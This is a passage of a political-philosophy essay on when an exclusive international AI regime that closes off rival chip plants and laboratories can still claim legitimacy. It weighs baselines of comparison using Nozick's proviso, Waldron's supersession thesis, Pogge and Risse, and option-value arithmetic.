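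Suppose the founders refuse to sell chips to the inclusive project. This is a real obstacle for an excluded state, which can't remove it, but the founders could start selling tomorrow. They therefore can't cite their own refusal as a reason they have to keep the regime exclusive.

This lets an evaluator use present facts and still disregard some of the costs. Suppose that of the transition cost of 40, 10 units would have come with any move, 20 come from chip restrictions still in force, and 10 come from lost skills. If the evaluator asks what the founders could do, the 20 drop out because the founders could lift the restrictions. The passing level then rises from 75 − 40 − 10 = 25 to 75 − 20 − 10 = 45. The regime delivers 50, so it still passes. If it delivered 40, it would fail this test but pass if the evaluator counted the full transition cost.

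The lost skills remain an obstacle, because nobody can restore them just by deciding to. Wiens borrows the idea of a dynamic duty from the philosopher Pablo Gilabert. If a reform is impossible now but an agent could foreseeably make it possible, the agent still has a duty to reform, which includes doing the preparatory work. The founders might have to spend several years training engineers from excluded states before an inclusive regime could open.

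Wiens, however, is writing about what justice requires, and Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set a lower standard for legitimacy. A regime that neglects a feasible reform may be unjust and still have the right to rule. Wiens also doesn't discuss obstacles that an institution built in the past and can no longer remove. His approach prevents the regime from lowering the standard it has to meet by closing off alternatives it could reopen today, but alternatives it has closed off permanently still lower that standard.

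### An earthquake and a buyout

Two imaginary regimes illustrate the remaining disagreement. Each delivers 50 units a year to its excluded states. Each once had a rival group of independent chip plants that would have made a safe inclusive regime easy to reach, and each failed the test while those plants were running. Then an earthquake destroyed the plants in the first case, and the regime bought and closed them in the second. The excluded states now have the same options in both cases, and the best one is worth 35 units after transition costs, so both regimes pass under the current baseline.

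Many people will feel that the second regime has the weaker claim. This may be partly because a regime that has bought out one rival will probably buy out the next. To set this prediction aside, suppose that the officials responsible have left, no other rivals are in sight, and both regimes will behave identically from now on.

The view that the two regimes are then equally legitimate is simple and usable. Evaluators need to study only the present, and excluded states in the same position get the same advice. If the buyout wronged those states, they may have a claim to compensation, but on this view that is separate from the regime's right to rule. However, the view implies that the second regime gained a right to rule, or at least a better claim to one, by signing a purchase contract. It went from failing the test to passing it within a day, although the only change for the excluded states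 was that they had lost something.

The opposite answer avoids that result, but it implies that two populations with identical prospects would have different reasons to respect the institutions that govern them, even though sabotaging either regime would hurt the same number of people equally badly. Anyone who gives this answer must also explain how long the buyout counts against the regime and what the regime could do to make amends.

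Buchanan and Keohane's definition of legitimacy suggests dividing the question in two, since it covers both the officials' justification for ruling and other people's reasons not to interfere. The reasons not to interfere seem much the same in both cases, because they come largely from the harm that disruption would do. The officials' justification is weaker in the second case, because they can no longer say that the lack of a better arrangement is not their fault, only that the one under which they exclude others is the best they have left available. On this view, others owe the buyout regime some forbearance, but it has a weaker claim to enforce its ban.

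The distinction depends on what the first regime does next. If the excluded states try to rebuild, the first regime may refuse to sell them the machines. The earthquake explains why they have no plants in the first year, but by the tenth year the main reason may be that refusal, and the two regimes will then be hard to tell apart.

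## Judging the regime by the alternatives it removed

If an excluded state has no chip plants because the regime refuses to sell it the machines, it can ask an evaluator to count the options it would have had without that refusal, along with the options it still has. This is the removed-alternatives baseline. On this baseline, a regime that bought out its rivals can fail when a regime that lost its rivals to an earthquake would pass.

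### A snapshot or a projection

A snapshot of the missing alternatives records them as they stood just before the regime closed them, while a projection estimates how they would have developed since. The baseline is what people could reach now if those alternatives had stayed open, so strictly it requires a projection. But a snapshot is easier to check, because it describes plants, budgets and staff that existed.

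Whether the exclusive regime passes can depend on the choice between a snapshot and a projection. Suppose it made the inclusive regime unavailable in year 8, when the inclusive regime would have been worth 70 units a year before transition costs. A snapshot uses that value, so with a transition cost of 10 and a margin of 10, the passing level is 70 − 10 − 10 = 50. The exclusive regime delivers 50 in year 15 and just passes. A projection uses the 75 units a year that the inclusive regime would have been worth by year 15, which raises the passing level to 55, so the exclusive regime fails.

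Snapshots undervalue new alternatives. The dozen states' shared laboratory was still a plan when the regime tightened its chip controls, so a snapshot from that time would show some signed agreements and no models. A regime that expected evaluators to use snapshots would have a reason to close rivals early. Closing them gradually would also make the damage look smaller. If the regime raised the transition cost by 3 units a year for ten years, comparison with a snapshot from just before the last increase would show only 3 of the 30 units of damage.

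Projecting how a lost alternative would have developed can also favour the regime, because the projection must include the ways the alternative could have failed as well as the growth it never had time to achieve. The dozen governments, for example, might have quarrelled over the laboratory's budget and abandoned it in year 11.

### The last water hole

The closest worked-out model of this baseline comes from the theory of property. John Locke thought that people could come to own unowned land by working on it, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) defends a weaker version of this condition, which is known as the Lockean proviso. On his version, taking an unowned thing doesn't create a permanent property right if people who can no longer use the thing are worse off as a result. Having less left to claim doesn't count as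 being worse off, and neither does losing customers to a competitor. A person who would otherwise violate the proviso may still take the thing if he compensates the others.

Nozick weakened Locke's condition because it would otherwise defeat every claim to land. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, retraces his argument with a newcomer who arrives when all the land has been taken. The last person to take land didn't leave enough for the newcomer, so that person's claim fails. But then the person before left too little for the last one, so that claim fails too, and so on back to the first.

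Nozick holds that the proviso still applies after the first acquisition, because each owner's title carries its "historical shadow". If nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may take some of it and buy the rest. He imagines a buyer who secretly makes offers to every owner at once. Each owner sells, believing that the others will still have water to spare. A regime that bought up the world's chip plants in this way could have a valid contract for every plant, but on Nozick's view the contracts wouldn't settle whether it could keep them all and exclude everyone else.

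Nozick's best-known example is a man who owns one of several water holes in a desert. If the other holes dry up through no fault of his, he may no longer charge whatever he likes for his water. Other people could drink from his hole if nobody owned it, so his ownership now makes them worse off, whatever caused the drought. In this respect the proviso is stricter than the removed-alternatives baseline, which counts only the alternatives that the regime itself removed.

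Nozick adds in a footnote that the case would be different if the man's water hole had survived because of special precautions he took. He doesn't elaborate, but his reason seems to be that there would be no water at all without this man. The founders of an AI regime could argue similarly. Suppose the inclusive regime would be worth 75 units with the founders' published safety research and 62 without it. If the evaluator compares the exclusive regime with a world that had neither the research nor the closures, the passing level is 62 − 10 − 10 = 42, and a regime that delivers 50 units passes.

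The answer depends on whether we imagine a world without the owner, where the water hole is dry, or one where he takes the same precautions but excludes nobody, so everyone drinks. Nozick's footnote suggests the first, and *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* states a version of the proviso that explicitly uses the closest possible world without the owner. The removed-alternatives baseline uses the second, because it takes away only the closures. That seems right when the dispute is about the regime's claim to exclude, since the founders can deserve credit and payment for their research without excluding anyone. The founders' argument is stronger if they would never have done the research without the prospect of exclusive control, because the second world is then unrealistic.

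### How long a head start should last

The founders can also say that they built frontier AI instead of finding it like a water hole in a desert. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which a medical researcher makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on her own terms. She doesn't violate the proviso, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. A regime that merely kept its models to itself would be in her position. An exclusive regime also stops other people from building their own models, as if the researcher had blocked access to the chemicals, and Nozick is much less comfortable with that.

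Nozick argues that an inventor doesn't deprive anyone of a thing that wouldn't exist without him, but that his patent does deprive people who later invent the same thing independently. Nozick thinks they should be free to use and sell their invention, although they may have to prove that it was independent. Such people will be rare, because hardly anyone tries to reinvent something that already exists. Yet someone else would probably have thought of it eventually if the first inventor hadn't. Nozick therefore suggests that a patent should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken if nobody had known about the first invention.

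A lack of rivals in year 15 is therefore poor evidence that none would have appeared without the regime. The mechanism is different for AI, where a successful model encourages imitators and the regime has to hold them back with bans and chip controls. If anything, this strengthens the argument, because the regime is deliberately preventing the discovery that would have ended its head start.

Suppose that without the closures there would have been a 20% chance each year of excluded states independently developing the technology that an inclusive regime needs. The chance that they would have it by year *n* is

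1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 67% by year 5. To keep the example simple, hold the best alternative fixed at 45 units without the technology and 65 with it. The expected baseline in year 5 is then

0.33 × 45 + 0.67 × 65 ≈ 58,

and subtracting the margin of 10 gives a passing level of about 48. The table compares this with a yearly chance of only 5%.

| Year | Developed by then (20% a year) | Passing level | Developed by then (5% a year) | Passing level |
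|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 48.4 | 23% | 39.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 52.9 | 40% | 43.0 |
| 15 | 96% | 54.3 | 54% | 45.7 |

If the yearly chance of independent development is 20%, it would take 5 years on average, and a regime that delivers 50 units begins to fail in year 7. If the chance is 5%, it would take 20 years on average, and the regime begins to fail in year 28. A patent on Nozick's principle would last only as long as independent development would take, so it would expire somewhat sooner than the regime begins to fail. The regime gets the extra years because it delivers some benefit and has the margin in its favour.

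The gradual rise in the passing level resembles another of Nozick's cases, in which someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. This harms nobody at first, but as the years pass, it becomes more likely that others would have found it. Nozick suggests that the finder's right might then weaken. For example, he might lose the power to leave the substance to his heirs.

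An average can mislead, however, because the regime falls 5 units short if excluded states would have had the technology by year 5 and passes by 15 if they wouldn't. It might be more honest to report a 67% chance that the regime fails than that it passes by about 2 units. The yearly chance that excluded states would get the technology is also unlikely to stay constant, since frontier training is getting more expensive while better algorithms make a given level of ability cheaper to reach.

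### Cohen's objection

Nozick accepts that his proviso sets a low standard. He thinks private property makes a society so much more productive that the proviso would matter only in something like a catastrophe. He never spells out the baseline carefully, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, but it must be something like how well off a person would be if natural resources had remained in common.

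The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this compares private ownership with too few alternatives. In Mises Wire's summary, the proviso would allow one person to control all of a society's property if everyone else were slightly better off than without private property. But other arrangements are possible. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, considers joint ownership, in which everyone has an equal say over resources, and equal division of those resources. Otsuka lists further possibilities, such as letting people take resources if they pay everyone else a share of the value.

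The same thing happens in the running example. If the evaluator imagines that the regime had not closed off any alternatives, but compares it only with having no agreement, the excluded state gets 50 under the regime instead of 45 and has no complaint. The exclusive regime fails once the comparison includes the inclusive regime, which would give that state 65. A politician who defends an exclusive regime by describing how bad an open race would be is making Nozick's comparison. Buchanan and Keohane's condition avoids this mistake because it lets any acceptable alternative count against an institution.

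An inclusive regime counts as an alternative only if excluded states could have set it up if the exclusive regime had not closed off any options. This rules out arrangements that are merely imaginable, but the evaluator doesn't need to predict that the states would have done so.

*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* offers a libertarian reply that accepts Cohen's argument against the proviso and defends a theory of acquisition without one. On that view, the first person's claim to something doesn't depend on how latecomers fare compared with any alternative. The founders could use this view to defend owning their models, but it wouldn't explain why they may stop other states from using those states' own resources to build models.

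### Histories nobody can know

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised doubts about such comparisons in a 1992 article on historic injustice. Nozick had proposed to correct an injustice by estimating what people would own today if it had never happened. Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2019) summarises Waldron's reply with the example of slavery. If slave owners had paid their workers, some workers might have invested the money well and others might have lost it, so nobody knows what their descendants would have inherited. Even if we assume that everyone would have chosen sensibly, it is unclear why imaginary choices should create a debt, since Nozick's own theory gives moral weight to the choices people actually make. Waldron also asks why we should imagine away one injustice and leave all the others in place.

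The last question is fairly easy to answer here, because the evaluator is judging one regime. It makes sense to undo that regime's closures and leave other governments' trade barriers in place. The uncertainty about choices is more serious. It affects a comparison of options less than a calculation of inheritances, but governments' choices still affect which options stay open. Suppose that, if the regime had not closed the shared laboratory, it would have had a 5% chance each year of collapsing for other reasons. The chance that it would still exist is about 70% seven years after the closure, but only 8% after fifty.

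Nozick's patent argument works in the opposite direction, because the longer the closures last, the more likely it is that somebody would have found another way, even as any particular lost project becomes less likely to have survived. By year 50 an evaluator may have no idea what the alternative would look like and still have good reason to think there would be one. The evaluator can then doubt the regime's claim that nothing better was possible, but can't calculate from this how much better the alternative would have been.

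### When circumstances overtake a wrong

Waldron also argues that a change of circumstances can make a situation just even if it was created unjustly. He calls this supersession and illustrates it in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) with an example in which several groups on a plain each have a water hole. Group F invades group G's hole out of greed and insists on sharing it, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every other hole. G would now have to share its water with F even if F had never invaded, so F's use of the hole is no longer unjust.

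Waldron extends the argument to a case where F's people could have reached water in the west if they had stayed at home, but the invasion has left them stranded at G's hole. Their young children would die on the journey. The children did nothing wrong, so G must share with them, even though the injustice put them there. The circumstances that supersede a wrong can therefore include ones the wrongdoer created. The founders of an AI regime might similarly say that they were wrong to close the rival plants in year 8, but that millions of people have since come to depend on the regime.

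One worry is that this rewards anyone who can sustain an injustice for long enough. Waldron replies that the prospect of supersession is no reason to tolerate an injustice today. If anything, it is a reason to reverse the injustice quickly, since victims suffer more when they can see that they are losing their claim. But he won't ignore changed circumstances to deter future wrongdoers, and he compares doing so to hanging an innocent man as a warning to criminals.

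Waldron's examples help an exclusive regime less than they seem to. The drought obliges whoever has water to share it, but it never gives F a right to keep G away. He says that people who find themselves side by side must divide their resources justly, "as though they were a new community". For AI, this might mean that excluded states can no longer demand the return of an industry that would take decades to rebuild. They would still have a claim to a fair share of what exists now, and the regime would need another argument for excluding them.

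Supersession also isn't automatic. Waldron says in the 1992 article (quoted in Christie's *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*) that everything depends on which circumstances matter morally and how they have in fact changed. In a later reply to critics, he accepts that supersession can be a matter of degree, and he treats compensation for the original invasion as a separate question. Harrison (2021) builds on a similar distinction in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, arguing that new circumstances can defeat a claim to get something back without thereby defeating a claim to reparation for the wrong.

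Another critic, Douglas Sanderson, objects in his abstract, posted in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011), that the wrongs against Indigenous peoples are still going on. Waldron agrees that continuing injustices should stop, so part of their dispute is about which wrongs continue. An AI regime that still refuses to sell chips to a safe rival in year 15 can't treat the refusal as a past wrong.

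### People who would not have existed

If the regime hadn't closed a country's AI industry, the engineers there would have stayed, met different people and had different children. A girl born in that country in year 12 would probably never have existed. So if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the closure made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Meyer discusses it and supersession as two main doubts about claims based on historical injustice.

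In year 15 the problem affects only children and teenagers, since everyone older was alive before the regime began. After a century it would affect nearly everyone. One reply is that the claimants are states, and Brazil would exist with or without the closures. *Legacies of Historical Injustice* reports that the philosopher David Heyd denies that appealing to groups avoids the problem. His conclusion has some force if a state's interests are just its citizens' interests, because the regime also affects which citizens are born. Groups can also change beyond recognition, and Waldron points out that many descendants of nineteenth-century Maori tribes now live largely apart from them. The reply therefore works better for a state over a few decades than for a people over several generations.

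Comparative benefit is also easier to establish than a claim for damages. An evaluator can find that an inclusive regime would serve Brazil's population better without showing that any particular Brazilian would have been better off. The non-identity problem mainly makes it hard to say whom the regime should compensate, and for what.

### If somebody else would have done it

The founders may say that another power would have removed the alternatives anyway. Suppose there was a 60% chance of this, and that it would have left excluded states with 35 units instead of 65. The expected baseline then falls to 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 65 = 47, the passing level falls to 37, and the regime passes easily.

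Nozick mentions a case from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall in which a traveller reaches the only water in a desert a few miles ahead of some others and takes all of it. If the second traveller would have done the same, the third would have gone thirsty even without the first, so the first seems to have done him no harm. But the third would have had water if nobody had claimed the whole supply. Nozick mainly uses this second comparison, and it is the better one for judging exclusion. Under the first, two great powers that were both ready to shut down the same laboratory could each say the other would have done it anyway, and the excluded states would have no complaint against either.

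An earthquake that would have destroyed the laboratory, by contrast, belongs in the projection, because the excluded states would have lost the laboratory even if everyone had treated them properly. The threat from another power still matters to whether the founders' decision was reasonable. If they expected a rival to leave everybody else with 25 units, a regime that offers 50 may have been their best option. That is a reason not to blame them, but it doesn't show that excluded states have received what they would have had if nobody had wrongly closed their options.

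### Pogge and Risse on the global order

The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Mathias Risse disagreed over whether the global political and economic order harms the world's poor, a debate that depended on the same choice of baseline. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Risse considers three benchmarks. The historical one compares the present with the past, and by that measure the order has done very well. In 1820, about 75% of the world's population lived on less than a dollar a day (in adjusted terms), compared with slightly more than 20% when Risse wrote. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 years to 64 in the second half of the twentieth century.

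A second benchmark is how the world would have turned out if Europeans had never conquered so much of it. Risse thinks nobody can say anything about that, because it depends on the choices of people who were never born and on inventions that nobody made. Researchers can estimate how Poland would have developed outside the European Union by comparing it with similar countries, but there is no second world to compare with this one. He also rejects a fair state of nature as a benchmark, because it could show that things aren't as they should be but not who is to blame, so only the historical benchmark is left.

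In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge instead asks whether the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a just design of the global order. To avoid disputes about justice, he requires only that the order fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible. He argues that a feasible redesign costing the rich about 1% of the global product would avoid most severe poverty, and that those who impose the present design are therefore harming the poor. He isn't troubled by Risse's scepticism about alternative histories, because if nobody knows what would have happened, nobody can appeal to that history to defend the order either.

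Pogge also denies that improvement answers the complaint. He imagines a defender of American slavery in 1845 who says that slaves are better fed than before and that brutality is declining. Even if this were true, it wouldn't weaken a slave's claim to be free. Likewise, making an excluded state richer than it was in year 0 doesn't show that an AI regime was entitled to withhold something much better. Growth can even strengthen the complaint, because it makes the better arrangement easier to provide.

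An AI regime is somewhere between Risse's two examples. Fifteen years of known closures are far easier to reason about than five centuries of conquest. But a regime that covers the whole world, unlike Poland's case, leaves few unaffected countries for comparison. Where evidence is lacking, Pogge's method can still be used, since it requires a feasible alternative but not an alternative history. It also avoids the non-identity problem, because it doesn't depend on what a particular person would otherwise have had.

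However, his minimal standard would miss much of what worries excluded states. South Korea could lose its entire AI industry to a regime without anyone's human rights going unfulfilled. To count that loss against the regime, an evaluator would have to argue for a more demanding standard of justice, and states disagree about such standards.

### What failure would mean

An evaluator who is confident that the regime would have failed if it had removed no alternatives might conclude that it has no right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar argument by the philosopher Ralf Bader. Bader thinks that correcting political injustice requires moving to the institutions that would have arisen justly, in the same way that correcting economic injustice requires moving to the holdings that would have arisen justly. He is writing about Nozick's minimal state, but if his principle applied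 here, the inclusive regime should replace the exclusive one.

The same article describes a gang that seizes power through murder and plunder, then suddenly comes to respect everyone's rights. It suggests that we should judge the gang's state mainly by how it behaves now. This view seems more plausible than Bader's principle when people rely on the institution for their safety. It offers less support to a regime that still enforces its old closures, because that enforcement is part of how the regime behaves now.

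A milder conclusion is that the regime must restore the alternatives it can. It could sell the machines again or train engineers from excluded states, as Wiens's account of preparatory duties would suggest. It might also owe those states compensation for what they lose in the meantime. In the running example, giving an excluded state an extra 5 units a year would be enough for the regime to pass the test, but the state would need an extra 15 to have as much as it would have had under the inclusive regime. If the state has been short by 15 units in each of the seven years since year 8, the arrears come to 105 units.

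One could therefore use the founding baseline to judge whether the founders chose reasonably, the current baseline to judge whether an excluded state should stay or leave, and the removed-alternatives baseline to judge what the regime owes. The three verdicts in the running example would then be compatible. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon has botched an operation may do best to let the same surgeon finish it if no other is available, and still have a claim for damages.

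This division is helpful, but it leaves out the right to rule. If that right depends only on the current baseline, a regime can destroy every competitor and lose nothing except money. But people may have no reason to respect an institution they badly need if its right to rule depends only on the removed-alternatives baseline. Nozick's water hole example suggests an answer between the two. The owner of the last water hole keeps it but may no longer set whatever terms he likes. Likewise, a regime that passes only because it closed off alternatives could keep operating its models and data centres but would lose its authority to keep blocking the safe ones.

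### Paying to exclude forever

If AI made the regime's members wealthy enough, they might prefer to pay each excluded state 15 units a year, which would be a small expense. The regime could then match everything it had taken away and keep the ban permanently without failing the test. Nozick's theory seems to allow this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the proviso protects people only with a liability rule, which means that someone may take what they had without asking as long as he pays for it. Nozick justifies the minimal state in a similar way, arguing that a dominant protection agency may forbid its riskier competitors to operate if it compensates the people this disadvantages, for instance with free or subsidised protection.

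The money doesn't fully compensate the excluded states, because a payment that the founders can stop is worth less than an industry they can't take away. Suppose an excluded state receives 65 units a year, with a 10% chance each year that the payments stop for good and leave it with 30. The chance that they have stopped by the end of year 10 is 65%, so the state's expected annual benefit by then is 0.35 × 65 + 0.65 × 30 ≈ 42. That is less than it would have had with no agreement if the regime had not removed any of its alternatives.

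A secure fund could solve that problem, but the founders would still decide what the excluded states may build. Varden objects to Nozick's proviso on similar grounds, arguing that it leaves some people subject to the arbitrary will of others. An evaluator could try to put a price on this by asking how much an excluded state would accept to give up frontier development. Some governments might accept a modest sum, and others might refuse any offer. A liability rule treats both alike, because the regime pays what an evaluator thinks the loss is worth and the state cannot refuse.

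Compensation is easier to defend for what the regime can no longer restore, such as skills that died out years ago, than for keeping a safe laboratory shut. Nozick says independent inventors should be free to use and sell their inventions, and he doesn't propose paying them to leave those inventions unused. An excluded state that developed a safe frontier model on its own could claim the same freedom.

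## When closing an alternative is the regime's purpose

That freedom depends on the model being safe. Many people want an exclusive AI regime because they think some frontier models could cause a catastrophe, and a regime that never stopped anyone from building one would have failed at its main purpose. An evaluator therefore can't count every closed alternative against the regime.

### Protective and entrenching closure

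Protective closure means closing an alternative because it is itself dangerous, while entrenching closure means closing a safe alternative, which protects the regime from competition.

Whether a closure is protective or entrenching depends on how dangerous the alternative was, not on the founders' motives. If the founders close a safe laboratory because they sincerely believe it is dangerous, they deserve less blame, but the excluded states still lose a safe alternative. Shutting down a reckless rival protects people even if the regime acts out of self-interest and gains customers.

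The removed-alternatives baseline should undo only the entrenching closures. In the running example, the exclusive regime delivers 50 units a year but would have to deliver 55 if it had closed no alternatives, so it fails. If the inclusive regime would have been unsafe, however, it drops out of the comparison, and the best remaining alternative is no agreement, which would have been worth 45. With the margin of 10, the exclusive regime then needs to deliver only 35, so it passes.

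An evaluator can ask four questions to tell the two kinds of closure apart.

- Did the alternative meet the minimal moral standard?
- Was closing it necessary for safety?
- Would a narrower measure have been enough?
- Can the regime reopen it?

Buchanan and Keohane's minimal moral standard concerns actual violations of basic human rights such as physical security, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover a project that may never hurt anyone. But they also think the content of human rights can change as new threats to people's basic interests appear. A laboratory that knowingly runs a serious risk of killing millions of people doesn't seem to respect their physical security.

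A rival shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the regime sets for itself. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought defines safe models as ones that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, and that can't help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. If a rival's models meet this definition as fully as the project's own do, the project can't call them dangerous merely because some risk remains.

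It is hardest to judge whether closing a rival is necessary when the rival is careful but its existence makes the regime hurry. The founders might call that rival dangerous too, but part of the danger would come from their own response, and under Wiens's rule they can't cite their own unwillingness to slow down as a reason to close it. This doesn't settle the matter, because two careful developers may each speed up for fear that the other will. Still, an agreement on pace would address that fear more directly than closing one of them.

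Belfield describes several measures narrower than a ban. Governments could require approval before a large training run. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would show whether a chip was busy without revealing what it was computing. Inspectors could visit data centres, and independent testers could examine models before release. If such measures would have worked, the regime closed more than it needed to. Besides the uninspected laboratory, which may have been dangerous, it closed a separate and safe alternative, the same laboratory under inspection. The founders have a better case for complete closure if the laboratory refused inspection.

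Whether a closed alternative can be reopened matters because a danger can pass. Finke surveyed a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. He also warns that an actor may spend resources to keep limits in place after AI development has become safe. A closure that begins as protective can therefore become entrenching if the regime refuses to lift it after better safety methods arrive.

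### The same chips for a race or a safe project

These questions are harder to answer because reckless and careful projects need the same engineers, chips and clusters. A team that could win a race by skipping safety tests could also staff the shared laboratory that the dozen excluded states wanted. Belfield adds that advanced chips matter both for frontier training and for running finished models at scale, so withholding them also affects a country that only wants to use AI widely.

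MacAskill describes two ways other democracies might bargain with the United States. They could build up their own AI capabilities and threaten to cut corners, race faster or sell model weights to China. Or they could buy as many chips as possible and say they would use them only in an international project. These strategies can be hard to tell apart, because an inspector might find nearly identical data centres in both kinds of country and would have to decide whether to believe what the owners said about their plans.

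Chip controls are both powerful and imprecise because so few companies supply many steps in the AI supply chain. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. If one of these companies refuses to supply a country, it may stop a reckless project and a safe one at the same time. The control then protects against the reckless project but also entrenches the regime by closing off a safe alternative.

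Regulators also have to act early, because they may not learn what a model can do until after training or even after release. They therefore often use a training run's computing power to estimate how dangerous the model might be. The regime could also point out that a cautious government might lose an election and leave its clusters to a reckless one, but the regime's own clusters could end up under worse leaders too.

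### For and against a temporary monopoly

Some people would keep even careful rivals from building AGI for a while. MacAskill, for example, wants the international project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. He thinks a monopoly would give it the chance to pause and make it easier to secure the model weights, ban especially dangerous uses and prioritize uses with less military or economic value.

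His plan would speed AI up first. He wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down later. He thinks more control over AGI's development is worth AGI arriving earlier. But a rival that saw the project accelerate might accelerate too, and the project might then never get the lead it needs to pause.

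The main counterargument is that a monopoly concentrates power. MacAskill lists concentration and abuse of power, along with reduced innovation, among the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. His main hesitations about such a project include concentration of power, bad decision-making and bureaucracy. His partial answer is that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards, and because few democratic leaders want to become dictators.

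This answer is stronger for members than for outsiders. The members could restrain each other and still agree to keep everyone else dependent. MacAskill tells American readers that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". He offers this as a reason Washington might join, not as a justification for the project, but that dominance is also what excluded states have most reason to fear.

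Someone who worries more about concentrated power than about racing might prefer a limit on everyone's training runs, like the one Finke considers. That would slow all the signatories without reserving development for a few of them. But AI would still improve under the limit, and no developer would have a large lead that it could use to pause.

The length of the "temporary" period also matters. MacAskill's draft requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI takes a long time, the interim arrangement could last nearly two decades, and an excluded state could lose most of its experienced engineers by then. The definitive arrangements could also continue the monopoly, although MacAskill would like to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

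### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental policy. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't easily get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that the chance of learning more strengthens the case for postponing such a choice. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The benefit of being able to use later information is called quasi-option value, or simply option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

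Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. The decision-maker either commits in the first period or waits and chooses in the second, after the uncertainty has gone. For an AI regime that must decide whether to close a rival for good, let *A* be what the world would gain by later switching to the rival's alternative. *A* is negative if the switch would do harm, and staying with the regime counts as 0. Then

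option value = E[max(*A*, 0)] − max(E[*A*], 0),

where E means the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the expected result of learning first and then choosing. The second is the result of choosing now on the basis of the average. The first is never smaller, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and make the same choice as before. Fisher points out that this doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

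Suppose there is a 30% chance that research will show the alternative to be safe. Switching to it would gain 30 units if it is safe and lose 100 if it isn't. These are one-time totals for everyone affected, not yearly benefits to one state. The expected value of switching now is 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 100 = −61, so a regime that had to decide today would reject the alternative and get 0. If it could wait for the research, it would switch only if the alternative proved safe, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 30 = 9. The option to wait is therefore worth 9. If keeping the rival's laboratories open costs 5, doing so is worth 4 overall, even though the alternative will probably turn out to be unsafe.

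An irreversible choice can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. They also correct a critic who confused option value with the net benefit of preservation. Option value is never negative, but the net benefit can be, because preserving something means giving up the gains from developing it now.

### How a small risk changes the verdict

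For AI, the largest cost of preservation may be the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that keeping the laboratories carries a probability *p* of a loss of 1,000 units, perhaps because somebody could seize them and train a dangerous model. Keeping them is then worth

9 − 5 − 1,000*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 0.4%.

This assumes that closure is permanent. If the regime could close the laboratories now and reopen them for 20 units once research showed them to be safe, it would gain 30 − 20 = 10 in the good case, or 3 on average, without running the risk in the meantime. Keeping the laboratories open is better only if 4 − 1,000*p* is greater than 3, which requires *p* to be below 0.1%.

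| Chance of catastrophe if the laboratories stay open (*p*) | Gain from keeping them instead of closing them for good | Gain from keeping them instead of closing them with the option to reopen for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.2% | +2 | −1 |
| 1% | −6 | −9 |

If the regime's own staff estimate *p* at 1% and an outside panel estimates it at 0.2%, they will disagree about whether to close the laboratories for good. They can't learn from experience who is right. Even a thousand such laboratories would produce, on average, only about ten catastrophes at the higher estimate and two at the lower one, and there may be only a handful in the world. The regime may also be the only party with enough information to make an estimate, and it gains from a high one.

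The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold for permanent closure falls from 0.4% to 0.04%. For a loss of a million units, the threshold is 0.0004%, and hardly any laboratory could be shown to be that safe. A regime that treats human extinction as an almost unlimited loss could use this calculation to close nearly anything.

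But a monopoly can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose that without rivals there is an extra 0.7% chance that the regime's leaders seize power permanently, also a loss of 1,000 units. Avoiding that risk adds 7 units to the value of keeping the laboratories. Even if *p* is 1%, keeping them is then 4 + 7 − 10 = 1 unit better than closing them for good. The disagreement about a temporary monopoly is largely about which of these two probabilities is higher, and a regime that reports only the risk from its rivals omits the risk from its own monopoly.

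### Who has to prove the danger

The obvious objection to protective closure is that any regime can call its competitors dangerous. In AI the accusation will nearly always be plausible, because the same equipment has both safe and reckless uses and even a tiny chance of serious harm may be enough to support the charge. If evaluators accept the regime's claim, they will count every entrenching closure as protective, and there will be no alternatives left to restore in the removed-alternatives baseline.

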